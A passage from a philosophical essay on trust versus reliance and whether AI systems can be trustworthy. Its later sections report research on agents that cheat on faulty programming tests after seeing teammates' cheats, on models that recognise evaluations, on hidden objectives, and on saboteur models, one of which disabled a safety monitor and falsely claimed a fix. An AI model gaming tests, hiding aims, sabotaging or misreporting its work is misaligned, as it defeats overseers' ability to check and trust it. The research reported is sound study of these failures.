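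Madoff also meets the conditions for trust in some non-reductive accounts, though he does not trust his victims. Jones once held that trust involves expecting the other person to be moved by the thought that you are counting on her. Madoff expects this of his victims and exploits it. Holton and Pamela Hieronymi describe trust as reliance from the "participant stance", in which we treat someone as a responsible person with reasons of her own. Madoff also treats his victim as someone with reasons, which he knows well and which she may even have told him.

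Cogley argues that knowing a person's reasons does not turn reliance into trust. He imagines that a city hires him to ask drivers why they stop at junctions. One driver tells him she is afraid of accidents. On his way home he meets her at a junction and relies on her to let him go first. If she cut in front of him, he might be angry, but he would not feel betrayed.

Holton can answer that the stance he describes includes a readiness to feel betrayed, which Madoff lacks. That answer gives the right verdict but doesn't explain why it would be inappropriate for Madoff to feel betrayed. Cogley's explanation is that the woman does not owe Madoff her goodwill.

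Ferrario takes the trickster as one sign that accounts of trust as reliance plus an extra factor are generally prone to counterexamples. No such account has won wide agreement, but the trickster refutes only particular proposals about the extra factor. It doesn't show that there is no such factor. Ferrario's own view is that all reliance involves some trust, and more trust the less the relying person needs to check. This awkwardly implies that Madoff trusts the victim he relies on, and trusts her a great deal if he is too sure of her to check. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to look for an extra factor.

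### The surplus lunch

Unlike the trickster example, a case of Hawley's reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves no dishonesty, so fraud cannot explain why trust is missing from it. A colleague misjudges quantities and regularly brings too much lunch to work, and you have come to count on eating the leftovers. You rely on her for lunch but do not trust her to provide it. If she brings the right amount one day, you go hungry, but you have no grievance.

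Hawley then changes the story so that the two of you enjoy eating together, your colleague describes what she plans to bring tomorrow, and you tell her you are looking forward to it. If she arrives without any food, it seems reasonable to feel betrayed and to expect an apology. The amount of food, your hunger and her past regularity can all be the same as before, but she has now made something like a commitment.

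The first version also counts against Baier's account if we add that the colleague is fond of you. She could throw the leftovers away, but she gives them to you because she likes to see you eat. You are relying on her goodwill as well as her poor judgement of quantities, and you still do not trust her to bring you lunch. Hawley uses a similar example against Holton. Her partner might come to rely on her to make dinner every night, and he would naturally treat her as a responsible person rather than a machine. But he may know that she would hate this to become a matter of trust, and then he need not feel betrayed if she doesn't cook one evening.

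Better evidence about what someone will do does not seem to be enough for trust. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes an example from Hawley in which two armed strangers meet in a desert in the Wild West, where everyone knows that no law applies. One of them may be extremely confident that the other will let him live. Hawley thinks it would still be inappropriate for him to trust or distrust the other man in this respect, because nobody there has promised to respect anyone's life.

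Hawley concludes that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. This theory has counterexamples too. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* describes Ethel, who needs someone to water her plants while she is on holiday. Alice promises to do it. Ethel turns her down only because another friend, Alistair, has been having a hard time and needs a reason to leave the house. Ethel trusts Alice to water the plants but does not rely on her. If that description is right, even the common assumption that trust includes reliance needs qualifying. One could say instead that Ethel is *willing* to rely on Alice.

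The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Andrew Kirton's objection to explaining trust in terms of commitment. A ship sinks, and an enlisted man struggling in the water trusts the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers are fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers save the officers first, and he feels betrayed because they nearly let him drown. He cannot be resenting a broken commitment, because the rescuers kept theirs.

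The examples of Kant, the trickster and the lunch all support the conclusion that trust takes more than relying on someone whose behaviour you can predict, though they leave much room for disagreement about what else it takes. But these examples involve people, who can owe each other things, and we don't usually think of software as owing us anything. If trust in a machine is possible at all, a critic of the reductive proposal still needs an example of a machine that has every listed property but that it would be a mistake to trust.

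### A mechanic with a clear explanation

Kearns describes a mechanic who explains that he hit the bonnet with a wrench. The explanation changes only what the customer knows about the repair. The example doesn't show that trust can be missing when every listed property is present, because this mechanic lacks one of them, accuracy.

Suppose a mechanic has correctly fitted new brake pads to a thousand cars. He lets customers watch through a window and explains each step. When one customer asks why he uses such good pads, he cheerfully replies that he would rather fit worn pads and charge for new ones, but the city inspects the brakes on every car that leaves his garage.

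The mechanic's explanation is clear and true, and his record is perfect. The customer may keep letting him work on her brakes, but she would be unwise to let him work on the gearbox, which nobody inspects. She now has good reason to distrust him in general, but it is less clear whether she should say she trusts him with her brakes. Those who think Potter's employer is only reliable will probably say the same of this mechanic. Walker could say that a man who does what he should because he fears the inspector is trustworthy with brakes.

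Both explanations give the customer reason not to trust the mechanic. The first shows that he does not know how to repair an engine, and the second shows that he knows how but does not care whether the customer's car is safe. Both would still get full marks on a measure of explainability that records only how well people understand an explanation.

### The face classifier

Durán and Pozzi consider a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, that predicts who is a criminal from facial traits such as the curvature of the mouth and the distance between the eyes. They cite a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang for a reported accuracy of about 95%. They grant that such accuracy would make the network reliable but deny that anyone can trust its outputs. A judge who sent someone to prison based on the curve of their nose would violate that person's rights to due process and a fair judgment.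 Moreover, nobody can say that the network takes responsibility for its output or has good intentions.

The network is opaque, so it is not a counterexample to the full list. It may be a counterexample to Søgaard's shorter definition, which requires only high accuracy and robust performance. That depends on whether 95% on a test counts as high accuracy at detecting criminals, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

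A network that identifies criminals by their faces can be highly accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose it classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else correctly, and that one adult in a hundred is a criminal. Among 10,000 adults, it flags 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 other people, so only about 16% of the people it flags are criminals. A test set in which half the faces belonged to criminals would not reveal this.

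Another problem is that the network may have learned to detect something else. If the photographs of criminals came from police files and the rest from company websites, it could score well by detecting differences in lighting or smiles. It would still score well on new photographs from those two sources, but not on photographs taken in the street, much as ALVINN drove well until the ditch was on the other side. Even if all the photographs came from one source, the labels would presumably record who had been convicted, and if the police were quicker to arrest people with a certain look, the network would learn whom the police tend to arrest. Even a program that read faces well could not tell from a defendant's face whether that person had committed a particular burglary.

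The example therefore seems to lack validity, one of the measurable properties, and the 95% figure makes that hard to see. Durán and Pozzi's own definition of reliance supports this reading, because it requires justified belief that an AI system's outputs are scientifically valid. They deliberately leave open whether validity means successful prediction, theoretical soundness or something else. The network may be reliable, as they suppose, if successful prediction is enough, but it is not if theoretical soundness is required, for the reason Buijsman gives against criminality scores based on faces.

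A critic might repair the example by stipulating that the network is open, fully explained, and right about who has actually committed crimes, in any country and with any camera. Imprisoning people for their faces would still be unjust, but the injustice would lie in what the judge does, and it would be just as great if the network had a mind and wished everyone well. So the repaired example is an objection to a way of using the system and does not isolate any part of trust. A defender could also point out that most official lists include fairness, which this system arguably lacks. A flu classifier also lacks responsibility and good intentions, so the face example adds nothing to that part of the argument.

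### Two advisers with the same record

A more revealing comparison would hold competence and justice constant and vary only whose interests a system serves. Suppose Ines has $100,000 to invest for a year and can use either of two AI agents, programs that recommend a fund and can buy it for her. The makers of the client's agent built it to maximise the value of her savings. A company that distributes funds built the seller's agent to maximise the company's commission. The fund managers pay this commission out of their own profits, and it has always been 0.5% of the value of the client's investment at the end of the year, whichever fund she chooses.

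| Fund | Expected value for Ines after a year | Seller's commission at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| North | $105,000 | $525 |
| Central | $104,000 | $520 |
| South | $103,000 | $515 |

Both agents recommend North. If *V* is the expected value of an investment, the client's agent looks for the fund with the highest *V*, and the seller's agent looks for the one with the highest 0.005 × *V*. These are always the same fund. Testers run both agents on the records of 50,000 clients, rich and poor, in rising and falling markets, with complete data and with gaps. The agents use the same forecasts, so they always give the same advice and make the same mistakes, which makes them equally accurate and equally robust under every condition tested.

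They are also equally explainable. The client's agent tells Ines that North has the lowest charges, so it will probably leave her with the most money. The seller's agent tells her the same and adds that a larger balance means a larger commission for the company. She understands both explanations, and both are true. Each maker has published the algorithm, the code and a log of every run, so anyone can look up what each agent maximises. If the company had concealed its agent's aim, the two agents would differ in transparency, and a defender of the reductive proposal could attribute any difference in trust to that.

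Many people would say that Ines can trust the client's agent with her savings but can only rely on the seller's agent. It would make sense for her to let the client's agent trade without asking her, but to check each recommendation from the seller's agent before accepting it. If that is right, two systems can have all the listed properties to the same degree and still differ in trustworthiness, so trustworthiness is not the same as having those properties.

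Whose interests an agent serves depends here on what its makers built it to maximise, so the verdict does not require either agent to have feelings. Someone who thinks trust always involves expecting real goodwill will say that neither agent has any and that Ines merely relies on both. The example works better for that reader with two human advisers who have given identical advice for years, one because she wants her clients to be comfortable in old age and the other because he wants his commission.

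After a poisoning scare, Baier says, we may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard the food on his shelves. We may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this does not reduce his profits. The seller's adviser is like this shopkeeper, but has no concern for customers.

Another of Baier's remarks is less helpful to the critic. She holds that trusting someone is rational if there is no reason to suspect that they have strong motives that conflict with what you are trusting them to do. As long as every fund pays the same commission, the adviser's greed does not conflict with Ines's aims, so by that standard she could rationally trust him too. The relationship also passes Baier's test for the moral decency of trust, which is whether each party would keep the qualities the other relies on after learning of that reliance. Ines relies on the adviser's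 wish for commission, and he would want it no less if she told him so.

In a less open variant, the adviser lets Ines believe that he is working for her, and after ten good years she discovers how he chose his advice. She has not lost any money, but she may reasonably feel betrayed. *On the Risks of Resting Assured* argues that someone can betray trust without disappointing it, and this would be an example. The variant is less useful against the reductive proposal than the version with two open agents, because Ines may be reacting to the concealment.

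A defender can first reply that our verdict on the original pair depends on predicting what the agents will do later. Everyone who hears the story knows that commissions change. Suppose the managers of South start paying 2%. The company's agent would then recommend South, because the company would earn $2,060 if Ines bought it and still only $525 if she bought North. That recommendation would have an expected cost to Ines of $2,000. The client's agent would still recommend North. The two agents have behaved identically so far only because the commission has never varied. People who would rather trust the client's agent may be responding to this expected difference in performance, perhaps without noticing that they have made a forecast.

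## Whether robustness already covers good motives

A defender of the reductive proposal can generalize from that forecast and argue that a bad motive matters to trust only because it would make someone behave badly in some situation. Since robustness is stable performance across situations, robustness over a wide enough range of them would include good motives. On this view, the seller's agent lacks robustness to changes in commission, and the testers missed the fault because they varied the clients and the markets but never the commission.

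A much smaller change than a 2% commission would expose it. If South's managers paid 0.51% instead of 0.5%, the company's agent would recommend their fund, and Ines would expect to end the year $2,000 poorer so that the company could gain 30 cents. An engineer could call this a robustness failure without mentioning motives.

### Honesty as robust truth-telling

Philip Pettit analyses several virtues in a similar way. According to Hurley's review of his 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Pettit thinks honesty provides a simple benefit, the truth, and provides it robustly. An honest person would still tell you the truth if a lie became convenient or profitable. An opportunist may tell you the same truth today, but could deceive you whenever a lie would serve their interests. Friendship provides favour robustly in the same way.

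For Pettit, honesty requires telling the truth only when someone needs the information, and stronger reasons may sometimes justify withholding it even then. He also thinks that we value honesty as an end in itself, and that beyond making deception less likely, it protects us from being at the mercy of another person's will. The reductive proposal needs only the idea that the difference between an honest person and an opportunist lies in what each would do if circumstances changed.

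### Which conditions count

The defence faces a dilemma about the range of conditions. If robustness means stable performance under tested conditions, the two agents are still equally robust, since they gave the same advice to all 50,000 clients. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, adopt a definition on which robustness is always relative to a particular kind of change, within limits set by what people can reasonably expect in the context. If commissions have been the same for as long as anyone remembers, a careful tester might reasonably not test what happens when they change.

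Suppose instead that robustness covers every possible condition. Nobody could test them all, and no system would pass. A climbing rope breaks if someone hangs a lorry from it, but it can still be trustworthy for climbing. A defender has to exclude such conditions, and the natural way is to count only those in which we trust the rope to hold. Then "robust" means little more than "does what it is trusted to do". Every trustworthy thing is robust in this sense, but calling it robust no longer explains why it is trustworthy.

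A defender can look for a range in between. Testers could simulate commissions from 0% to 5% on every fund, and the two agents would soon give different advice. This is a good reply in Ines's case, because the test is easy to run and gives a numerical result. But it works because the testers know what the seller's agent maximises. Otherwise they would have no more reason to vary the commission than the client's date of birth. They can use a suspicion about aims to choose their tests without making aims part of trustworthiness, much as a mechanic's hunch about where a car will rust isn't part of the car's condition. But any finite list of tests may still leave out the condition that matters.

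The wider notion of robustness still has some meaning. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and this is a real fact about the glass even though nobody can strike it in every possible way. But the proposal is to reduce trust to *measurable* properties, and people can't measure robustness broad enough to include every motive. The narrower robustness they can measure may miss a bad motive.

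### What 3,000 tests without a failure leave out

The rule of thumb for the alien device, that *n* successes put the failure rate below about 3/*n*, comes from a short calculation. Suppose testers run an agent on 3,000 cases drawn at random from their chosen conditions, and it never fails. If its failure rate under those conditions were *q*, the chance of such a record would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

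*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) contains a real calculation of this kind. Its method turns written descriptions into a formal engineering language and revises each draft until it conforms to the rules. All 604 test cases conformed in the end, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases like those tested. The paper adds that this does not extend to arbitrary descriptions.

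Now suppose that one real use in 200 involves a condition that the testers left out, and that the agent always fails under it. The overall failure rate is

1/200 × 1 + 199/200 × *q*

which is 0.5% even if *q* is zero. In a million uses there would be at least 5,000 failures, whereas the test result suggests fewer than about 1,000.

More tests of the same kind would not help. A million without a failure would lower the upper limit to 0.0003%, but the real rate would still be at least 0.5%. If testers instead drew 3,000 cases at random from actual use, the missing condition would appear about 15 times, and the chance of missing it entirely would be about 3 in 10 million. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a claim of reliability has to specify the users and the conditions of use. Two people can run the same program and see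 very different failure rates if one often triggers a fault that the other rarely does. This fits Søgaard's definition, which requires robust performance across a particular user's tasks. But the commission may change next year, and testers cannot draw cases from use that has not happened yet.

Rare failures take many tests to measure, even when the tests do cover them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million random tests. They also found that language models' failures on simple arithmetic problems cluster on a few inputs. In one set of problems about coloured balls, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Concentrating their tests on inputs like these reduced the number needed by a factor of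 up to 156.

Such a search has to find some failures before it can learn where to look, and the seller's agent has produced none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond the test set in another way, using the queries most likely to produce a bad response to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. This could warn a company that a rare failure will appear once millions of people use its model, but only if the tested queries give some sign of it.

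### Whether machines hold back

Søgaard dropped Jones's requirement of responsiveness because he thought that only people can hold back a competence they have. That was reasonable for the steering networks and text classifiers in his examples, but it is harder to defend for the language models of 2025 and 2026. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can often recognise that they are being evaluated. They may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

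Models may also behave differently because of what other models do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them sessions of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code specially to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated.

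Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

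These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one). But in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated again. Models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

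Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may work as permission, or the teammate's code may simply supply a method the agent had not thought of. Changing only the label had an effect, which supports the permission explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that having the method matters too. Vaid also looked inside one small open model for a signal associated with being told that cheating is allowed. The signal was stronger when the model saw an accepted cheat than when it saw the same cheat without a label, but the margins of error overlapped.

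On either explanation, most of these agents could follow the rule and did so when they worked alone. The same model with the same rule in its instructions then broke it after seeing a teammate's work. This is a gap between having an ability and using it, even if the agents have no will, and Jones's requirement was meant to guard against such a gap. Søgaard's reason for dropping the requirement is therefore weaker than it was in 2023.

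His definition can survive this. If a model cheats when its teammates do, it is not robust to that condition, and Vaid has shown how to measure the fault. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the same test. But someone who had tested gpt-5.6-luna one agent at a time would have found a low rate of cheating and had no particular reason to suspect more. A defender of the definition can add each such condition to the tests, but only after someone has discovered it.

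### Searching a model for a hidden aim

Inspection may reveal a fault that no test has triggered. Ines can read the published code of the seller's agent, see what it maximises, and work out what a change in commission would do. A large neural network has no line of code that shows what it is aiming for. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an exercise to test whether investigators could find a model's aim anyway.

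Some researchers trained a language model to pursue a form of cheating on its training scores and to hide that objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check the teams' answers, which is impossible with an ordinary model. But an aim deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

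Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeats the exercise with AI investigators that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. A single investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's workings were both key to success, which supports the claim that transparency can reveal what conversation alone misses.

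Sheshadri and colleagues obtained a less favourable result with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which worked entirely from outside by having each model continue a wide variety of texts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped with some models but never did as well as the best outside tools. For the models that were hardest to investigate, the average success rate across all tools was only 22%. These results fit Søgaard's view that more data can substitute for transparency, but they also show how often both can fail.

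Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found that test results can contain evidence of sabotage that is easily missed. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work for Anthropic and gave a human auditor two hours to tell them from two harmless versions. Averages over about 2,100 test conversations revealed only one of the three. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, that model made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem. The auditor found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. The researchers had not trained any of the three to hide its sabotage, so the result is only weak evidence about models that do hide it.

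The saboteurs did most of their damage in work for Anthropic, and on most other tasks they were hard to tell from the harmless versions. A saboteur that was perfectly accurate and robust for everyone except Anthropic would, by Søgaard's definition, be trustworthy for a florist who used it to write invoices. A defender of the definition can accept this, since the model would always work well for the florist. But if she learned about the sabotage, she might still prefer a different model, either because she doubts that the sabotage will stay limited to Anthropic or because she objects to what the model is trying to do.

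None of this makes transparency part of trustworthiness. Publishing the code of the seller's agent doesn't improve the agent, though Ines can learn from it that she should check the agent's advice. A sealed program that really sought the highest value for her savings would be better to trust, if she could know that it did. Transparency is still evidence, as Søgaard holds, but it is less clear what it is evidence of. Pomerleau's discovery that ALVINN had learned to detect the ditch mattered only because the car would swerve without one. The teams in Anthropic's exercise found an objective. A defender can treat that too as a warning of future failures, but a critic will say that the objective itself makes the model untrustworthy and that the failures are only its effects.

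The defender could also accept the critic's description and add the objective to the list. This is easy for Ines's agents, because anyone can read their objective in the code. The formula for trustworthiness would keep its form, but *M* would now include what a system is trying to achieve and for whom, which is much closer to a motive than to a test score. It is also doubtful that the objective counts as measurable for the models that investigators identified only about a fifth of the time.

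### Ill will that never shows

If bad motives matter only because of what they might lead to, a motive that is certain to lead to nothing should not matter. Hurley raises a related problem for Pettit. He imagines a stranger who has been permanently conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do him favours. The stranger might be even more dependable than Hurley's friends, but Hurley would not think he had gained a friend.

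The conditioned person could also bear ill will. Suppose a night nurse wants one of her patients dead, but conditioning has left her unable to harm him, whatever happens on the ward and however sure she is that nobody would find out. She gives him the right dose every night. If he learns all this, he has no reason to start checking his medicine, but he may well say that he does not trust her and is only relying on the conditioning, as he might rely on a lock. If he is right, she is fully robust but still not trustworthy.

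A defender can reply that trust is limited to particular tasks. The patient can trust her with his medicine, and what he misses is kindness, which people also want from a nurse. It is hard, too, to keep the certainty in mind while judging the case. Anyone who imagines the conditioning wearing off one night has imagined a situation in which her hatred would show, and broad robustness already takes account of that. (It cannot take account of every change in a person, though, or no friend would be trustworthy, since an injury to the brain can end anyone's affection.)

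Some philosophers would deny that a person could have a wish that made no difference to anything they would do. But the nurse's hatred affects what she does outside the task. She might smile at the news that the patient was getting worse, or tell a colleague that she hoped he would die. The case requires only that her ill will never affect the task, and testing how robustly she performs the task cannot reveal ill will of that kind.

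The same test gives a different result for Ines's two programs. Suppose it were certain that every fund would always pay a commission of exactly 0.5%. The two agents would then rank all funds identically in every possible market. They would differ only by a constant factor, and a programmer could turn the seller's agent into the client's agent by deleting the multiplication by 0.005, without changing any recommendation. Ines would seem to have no reason to check one agent's advice more than the other's. This suggests that people who preferred the client's agent in the original story were making a forecast. But many would still see a difference between two human advisers under the same fixed commission, because only one of them cares what happens to Ines.

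## What else trust may contain, and whether an AI system can supply it

If many people would trust only the human adviser who cares about Ines, that care is one candidate for the extra factor. Annette Baier calls it goodwill. Karen Jones proposes responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you, Russell Hardin proposes an interest in keeping the relationship going, and Katherine Hawley proposes a commitment. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, notes that Jones, Hardin and Hawley differ on, among other things, whether trustworthy people must care about the truster directly and whether they must be motivated by realising that someone trusts them. These differences matter for AI because a machine that could never care about anyone might still be able to keep a commitment.

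### Goodwill and responsiveness

Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will" or lack of goodwill. The word "accepted" can mislead. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explains that trust need not begin with a voluntary act, and that the person who trusts need not have thought about betrayal.

Goodwill explains why we leave so much to the judgement of people we trust. Even sending a child to post a letter leaves something to the child's judgement. Baier recalls that in Washington on an inauguration day the authorities sealed the mailboxes. A child who wants to help will bring the letter home, whereas one who merely follows orders might leave it on the pavement. But goodwill has to stay within the limits of the task. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it is untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kindly he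 means it.

Baier's own example of surrender is harder for her to explain. Soldiers who raise a white flag trust the enemy not to fire, although the enemy was trying to kill them a minute earlier. Baier allows that the enemy's goodwill may be minimal. But if it amounts only to not shooting people who have surrendered, it doesn't explain why the enemy holds fire. A commitment to the laws of war explains this better.

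Jones's 1996 account combines goodwill with responsiveness. Her later definition of trustworthiness drops goodwill and keeps competence and responsiveness. Responsiveness now means treating the fact that someone is counting on you as a compelling reason to act. Jones adds that we want trustworthy people to let us know who they are, so we can place our trust wisely.

Responsiveness explains how trusting someone can lead them to act as you hope. If you tell a friend that you are counting on her for a lift to the hospital, you give her a new reason to come. In *Making Trust Safe for AI*, Viehoff (2023) observes that this is a compelling explanation of how trust produces cooperation.

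Jones's account fits some professional trust less well. A defendant trusts a judge to apply the law, and a judge who favoured him because he was depending on her would be a bad one. Jones can answer that the defendant is counting on the judge to be impartial, and that she responds to that. But a judge who would be just as impartial if nobody were counting on her seems no less trustworthy.

### Encapsulated interest and commitment

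In a passage from his 2002 book quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, Hardin uses the term "encapsulated interest" for the motive of someone who takes your interests seriously in order to keep the relationship going. This motive requires neither affection nor sympathy. For example, a baker who wants you to come back has a reason not to sell you stale bread.

Not every incentive is a basis for trust. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, reports Hardin's example of someone who holds a gun to your head. The gunman knows that you have an overwhelming interest in obeying, and Hardin thinks this degree of certainty makes trust irrelevant.

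The theory suits commerce, where people often trust each other without being friends, and it points to evidence a truster can obtain, such as what the other party would lose if the relationship ended. It is less suited to trust between people who will never meet again. Baier mentions the strangers we ask for directions in a foreign city. They have nothing to gain from dealing with us again, yet we trust them to tell us the truth or admit that they don't know the way. Hardin could reply that this is only a general expectation about people, but then his theory leaves out a very common kind of trust.

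On Hawley's theory, trust requires a commitment, whatever the trusted person's motive. The theory's main advantage is its treatment of distrust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it. This explains why neither trust nor distrust suits the armed strangers in the desert. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* applies a similar theory to politics and argues that rival accounts fail to distinguish trust from reliance and from distrust.

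Hawley's theory depends on the notion of a commitment, which she explains without explicitly defining, according to the summary of her chapter *Trust and Distrust*. This makes the theory flexible but hard to refute. Infants pose a more definite problem, because they have no concept of a commitment. Paul Faulkner argues that an account of trust should not require concepts that a small child lacks, since an infant trusts its mother. Hawley could say that the infant merely relies on its mother, but many people would regard its attitude to her as one of the clearest examples of trust.

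Joshua Kelsall accepts that trust involves commitment but denies that it is a form of reliance. He argues that treating trust as reliance cannot explain how people come to trust each other again after a betrayal. If he is right, trust is not "reliance plus an extra factor", and an analysis of trust should not start from a system's reliability.

### The view that people can only rely on AI

Most of these theories seem to exclude machines. Zanotti and colleagues set out the argument that several critics of "trustworthy AI" have in common:

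1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the truster, or adheres to moral obligations towards them.
2. AI systems lack motives, goodwill and moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion means that the question of trustworthiness does not apply to AI systems, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. They are therefore not untrustworthy in the way a swindler is.

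Mark Ryan reaches this conclusion by considering three kinds of trust, which Durán and Pozzi describe. Affective trust requires the other party to have your interests at heart. Normative trust requires a party who can bear moral responsibility. Rational trust requires only a judgement that the other party is likely to perform as expected. A machine could meet that condition, but Ryan thinks this is just reliance. He would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop it. Joshua Hatherley argues that I rely on you when I predict that you will do something, but trust you when I judge that you ought to do it.

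Hatherley's distinction works only if the "ought" is moral. We can also think that a lift ought to stop level with the floor, and a passenger who trips may complain that it didn't. If that kind of expectation were enough for trust, we could trust lifts. He therefore has to explain why trust requires a specifically moral expectation.

Other critics object to the effects of talking about trust in AI. Joanna Bryson fears that companies will escape liability by blaming the supposed autonomy of their software. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt worry that patients who learn to think of trust as accuracy will undervalue what they can expect from a doctor. These are reasons to be careful with the word, but they do not show that trust in AI is impossible, because a way of talking about machines could mislead people and still be accurate.

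### Trust in the people behind a system

Under Philip Nickel's theory, people can trust a system while holding its makers responsible for it. He argues that to trust something is to give it discretionary authority over a matter of value, expecting both that it will perform well and that it ought to. Suppose a doctor lets a program estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She has given the program authority over a question she used to answer herself, and she expects it to do what its makers built it to do. If it fails, she blames the designers, because the moral obligation to make it work was theirs and not the program's.

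Viehoff objects that if the doctor feels betrayed by the designers, she must have trusted them and not the program. This inference seems hasty. She might trust a company's engineers in general but refuse to let its newest program make the estimate. She might also let an excellent program make it even if she dislikes the company behind it. Trust in the program and trust in its makers can vary separately, even if only the makers can deserve blame.

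Unlike Nickel, Margit Sutrop holds that when we speak of trust in AI, we really mean trust in the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. This leaves ordinary theories of trust intact, because people can have goodwill and keep commitments. It also fits the case of the woman whose driverless car was safe by luck, although its maker had lied about the tests. But many people contribute to a large system, and it may keep learning after they have moved to other jobs, so it can be hard to say whom its user trusts.

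The natural alternative to trusting the machine is to trust the company that makes it, but Hawley doubted that we can trust groups. According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley's main reason was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. If she was right, trusting the manufacturer instead raises the same problem. Jones disagrees because she thinks firms and government bodies have wills and can therefore be trusted.

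Trusting the institutions around a technology also differs from trusting the technology itself. Rathkopf and Heinrichs compare this to the difference between trusting a prison system and trusting a prisoner. People may sleep soundly near a prison because its guards do not trust the inmates. Similarly, a patient may trust a hospital because its doctors treat an AI system's output with suspicion.

### Obligations that come from a function

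Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion think AI systems can already be trustworthy, without any goodwill. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. In *Trustworthy AI*, their reply to four critics, they explain how a machine can have obligations. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it ought to beat. AI systems also have functions, and are trustworthy to the extent that they are disposed to fulfil them in the way they were designed or selected to.

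Dong-yong Choi denies that having a function creates an obligation. Kelp and Simion reply that the "ought" applies only when a thing is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs breaks no obligation. This explains when the obligation applies, but Choi asked why there is one at all. A landmine has a function too, and it would be strange to say it has an obligation to explode. Kelp and Simion can say they mean "ought" only in the sense that a heart ought to beat, but that is weaker than the moral sense Hatherley has in mind.

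Choi also points out that someone who tends to do more than duty requires seems more trustworthy than someone who does only their duty, although both are equally disposed to meet their obligations. Kelp and Simion respond by comparing two nurseries with the same record. If one gives the children a sticker every Friday, parents may prefer it, but it is no more trustworthy. If one serves more fruit, it may be more trustworthy, but only because moral and social norms already require nurseries to feed children well. The example works because we know roughly what nurseries ought to do, whereas it is less clear what a new kind of software ought to do beyond its specification.

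Fei Song defends goodwill as a part of trust. She argues that if machines could be trustworthy, they could also betray us, which seems absurd. Kelp and Simion offer two replies. If feeling betrayed is appropriate when someone fails to do what they ought to do, then machines can betray us, because there are things they ought to do. If machines cannot betray us, then on Song's view we are wrong to think we trust our cars, and she needs to explain why nearly everyone makes this mistake. They add that the official motto of the United States is "In God we trust", although a perfectly good and all-powerful God could not betray anyone.

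Song proposes instead that we trust the whole network around a system, provided that its people have goodwill and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that such a network can still treat a group unjustly, as in systemic racism, even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. This reply also counts against Sutrop's view if she thinks that well-meaning developers are all a user needs.

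### A trustworthy recommender of conspiracy theories

J. Adam Carter objects that Kelp and Simion's account seems to make a system maximally trustworthy if it performs a harmful function perfectly. He describes YouTube's recommender system as optimised to keep people watching, which it might do perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion could avoid this by counting only functions of representing the world accurately, but then their account would not cover a system that writes useful code. Rune Nyrup raises the same objection about systems that work against their users.

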